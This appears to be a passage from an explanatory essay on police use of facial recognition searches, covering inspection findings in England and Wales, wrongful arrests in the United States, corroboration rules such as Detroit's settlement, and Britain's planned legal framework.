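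Human review also fails when reviewers explain away evidence against a match. In the Madrid case, the fingerprint examiner attributed a part of the print that didn't fit to a separate touch. Differences between faces are even easier to explain away, because a beard can grow, weight can change, and a camera can make skin look lighter. Each explanation may be reasonable, but a reviewer who needs several of them should become less confident in the match.

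### What inspectors found in England and Wales

After tests showed that the national search algorithm was biased, the Home Office asked HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, to examine how forces used it. At the time, police were confident that their existing training and procedures protected the public, according to the Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*.

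The inspectorate's report of November 2026 found that some investigators didn't know a match was only intelligence, and that some hadn't made enough further inquiries before acting on one. In a small number of cases, officers relied on the results so heavily that it led to "inappropriate investigative action", as Bot Mutiny quotes the report. Pete Fussey said the report contained examples of investigators accepting the computer's suggestions without further checks.

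Some errors began before the search. Inspectors found that users had uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. If the software searches the wrong face in a group, it may correctly identify a bystander. A reviewer who compares that face with the bystander's custody photograph will rightly confirm the match, but police will have the wrong suspect.

Inspectors also found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, so searches could return people who shouldn't have been in the gallery. Deleting those photographs would prevent false matches to them without relying on anyone's ability to compare faces.

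Police made 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them, or about 216,000, returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026). Police chiefs recorded a lower share, 56%, before they briefly raised the threshold in 2024, although the two figures may count different things. Neither measures how often the right person was among the results.

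"A small number of cases" is not an error rate either. CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, also reports that police didn't always log their use of the system. Inspectors can't easily find a wrongful arrest that began with a search if the case file doesn't mention the search. The inspection does establish that the manual checks the Home Office relied on weren't happening consistently.

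### What investigations found in the United States

New York's police policy describes a facial recognition match as "solely an investigative lead and not probable cause for arrest". In August 2025, after the arrest of Trevis Williams, the Legal Aid Society, which represents people who can't afford a lawyer, asked the city's inspector general for the police to investigate whether officers were following the department's rules. Its letter, *Violations of NYPD’s Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), began with alleged breaches of policy. The police department replied that it doesn't use the technology to establish probable cause, according to Gothamist's *Legal Aid Society calls for investigation into NYPD’s use of facial recognition*.

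The city's Department of Investigation has since made 17 recommendations. The police Intelligence Division ran about 26,000 face searches in 2025, and about a third of them, nearly 9,000, went ahead without a supervisor's review, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026).

A supervisor who looked at the same two faces might not have caught many false matches, but a supervisor can catch other errors without being good at comparing faces. For example, New York investigators broke department policy by searching with public photographs of celebrities who resembled their suspects. The software then looked for people who resembled the celebrity instead of the suspect. Anyone who checked the source of the photograph could have stopped such a search.

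The same problems occur outside New York. *Arrested by AI*, a Washington Post investigation published in January 2025, examined police departments across the country. Of 23 departments with sufficiently detailed records, 15, in 12 states, had arrested people after a software match without independent evidence linking them to the crime. The Post also identified eight people whom police had wrongly arrested after a match.

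The 23 departments weren't a random sample, and the figures don't show what share of arrests lacked other evidence. A department counts among the 15 whether it did this once or many times. Still, the practice was clearly not limited to one careless detective or one badly run force. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, concludes that police can't be trusted with the technology, however accurate it is. A list of failures isn't enough to support that conclusion, which also depends on what the searches achieve and whether stricter rules would work.

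### Does it help to call a match only a lead?

Police wrongly arrested Robert Williams and Trevis Williams despite the warning that a match is only a lead. The warning doesn't specify what else police need before making an arrest. If an officer's own comparison or a witness's choice of the same face from a line-up is enough, police can satisfy the rule without finding any evidence independent of the resemblance.

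Several US states have made the rule law. Washington State, for example, forbids police to use a match as the sole basis for probable cause. Thames Valley Police could have argued that Choudhury's arrest complied with such a law, because officers had also made their own visual assessment. Maryland's law, in force since October 2024, is stricter because it requires additional evidence that police obtained independently. But a force might argue that a witness's choice from a line-up is independent, since the witness is not the operator.

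Under the June 2024 settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit, Detroit police may not arrest someone based only on a facial recognition match, or only on a match followed by a photo line-up. They may hold the line-up only if they already have independent and reliable evidence connecting the suspect with the crime. They need this evidence first because once a witness has picked a lookalike, later evidence can't undo the effect on the witness's memory.

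The settlement also requires training and an audit of cases since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. The court can enforce the settlement for four years. If police had followed its rules, they would not have arrested Robert Williams, because their only evidence was the match and the line-up. However, some guilty suspects will also escape arrest when the only evidence is a good match and an honest witness.

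No published study seems to have tested whether such rules reduce wrongful arrests, and counting known cases won't settle the question soon. Detroit had three known cases between 2017 and the settlement, or about one every two and a half years. Even if nothing had changed, there would be roughly a one-in-three chance of seeing no new case in the 29 months since. An audit of how many arrests had independent evidence beforehand would provide an answer much sooner.

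Courts can enforce a corroboration rule only if the defence knows that police ran a search, so disclosure is part of the safeguard. If police report that a witness identified the suspect but don't explain how the suspect came to be in the line-up, they hide the weakness of the evidence.

### The British plan for a new law

In November 2026 the British government said it would create a legal framework for police use of face recognition. A new watchdog will be able to seek a court injunction against forces that persistently break the rules, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Police technology will have to pass independent tests for bias, and a statutory code of practice will set standards for all forces. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) states that the framework will also cover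 other public bodies.

The announcement doesn't require police to corroborate a match before they arrest someone. Its most specific limit on police use is that they should use the technology only when they believe wanted people could be in an area. That limit makes sense for live cameras, but it wouldn't have helped Choudhury. The code of practice could still require corroboration, and Detroit's rule would be a good model.

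William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but said it lacked detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked which safeguards would be in the law and which only in the code, and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. The answers matter for arrests because a watchdog would have to inspect individual case files to find out whether police had other evidence.

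The government also said that a new algorithm for retrospective searches would be available to forces from 2027. It should produce fewer false matches and smaller differences between racial groups. But a more accurate algorithm finds closer lookalikes, and the officers who review them may trust it more. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, supported the plan partly because a police officer would make the final decision, although police officers also made the final decision in Choudhury's case.

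### How many wrongful arrests are there?

Police can fairly say that known wrongful arrests are rare. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine in the United States by March 2026, and CBS News reported more than a dozen in June. Even the higher figure is very small compared with the 26,000 searches that one division of one police department made in 2025. In Britain, besides Choudhury's case, South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man they had wrongly arrested after a face recognition match and held for 13 hours.

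The searches also solve crimes. The Home Office's 2023 factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* says an identification can take minutes instead of about 14 days, and describes an attack that police solved this way. A faster arrest may prevent another assault. Without the software, police would rely more on appeals to the public and on officers who think they recognise someone, and those methods also lead to wrongful arrests. A fair comparison would count the innocent people police arrest for each crime they solve, with and without the software.

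Nobody has the figures for that comparison. The College of Policing's *Retrospective facial recognition (RFR) to identify suspects of acquisitive crime* lists Cheshire police's use of retrospective searches against theft and similar crimes as "untested". Stories of solved crimes show that the searches can work, but not how many of those crimes police would have solved anyway.

The known wrongful arrests are a minimum. In most, the person arrested found out about the search, could prove their innocence and had a lawyer or journalist to publicise the case. A person whom police question for an hour and release may never learn why they were a suspect. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch made this point about gaps in British police logs. Some innocent people may also plead guilty to a minor charge to get out of jail, and those cases would appear in official records as successes.

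The rate of wrongful arrests is very uncertain. The published figures are compatible with one wrongful arrest for every 100,000 British searches that return a result, or one for every 1,000. With roughly 216,000 such searches a year, the lower rate would mean about two wrongful arrests a year, similar to the number that have become public, and the higher rate would mean about 216.

Forces could narrow this range by recording what happened after each search, including any stop, interview or arrest, and why they released a suspect. They could then review a random sample of cases in which police took action but brought no charge. Choudhury has asked for more transparency about the number of wrongful arrests. Thames Valley Police told him they saw no need to raise his arrest as part of "wider organisational learning", because the use of face recognition was already under review.
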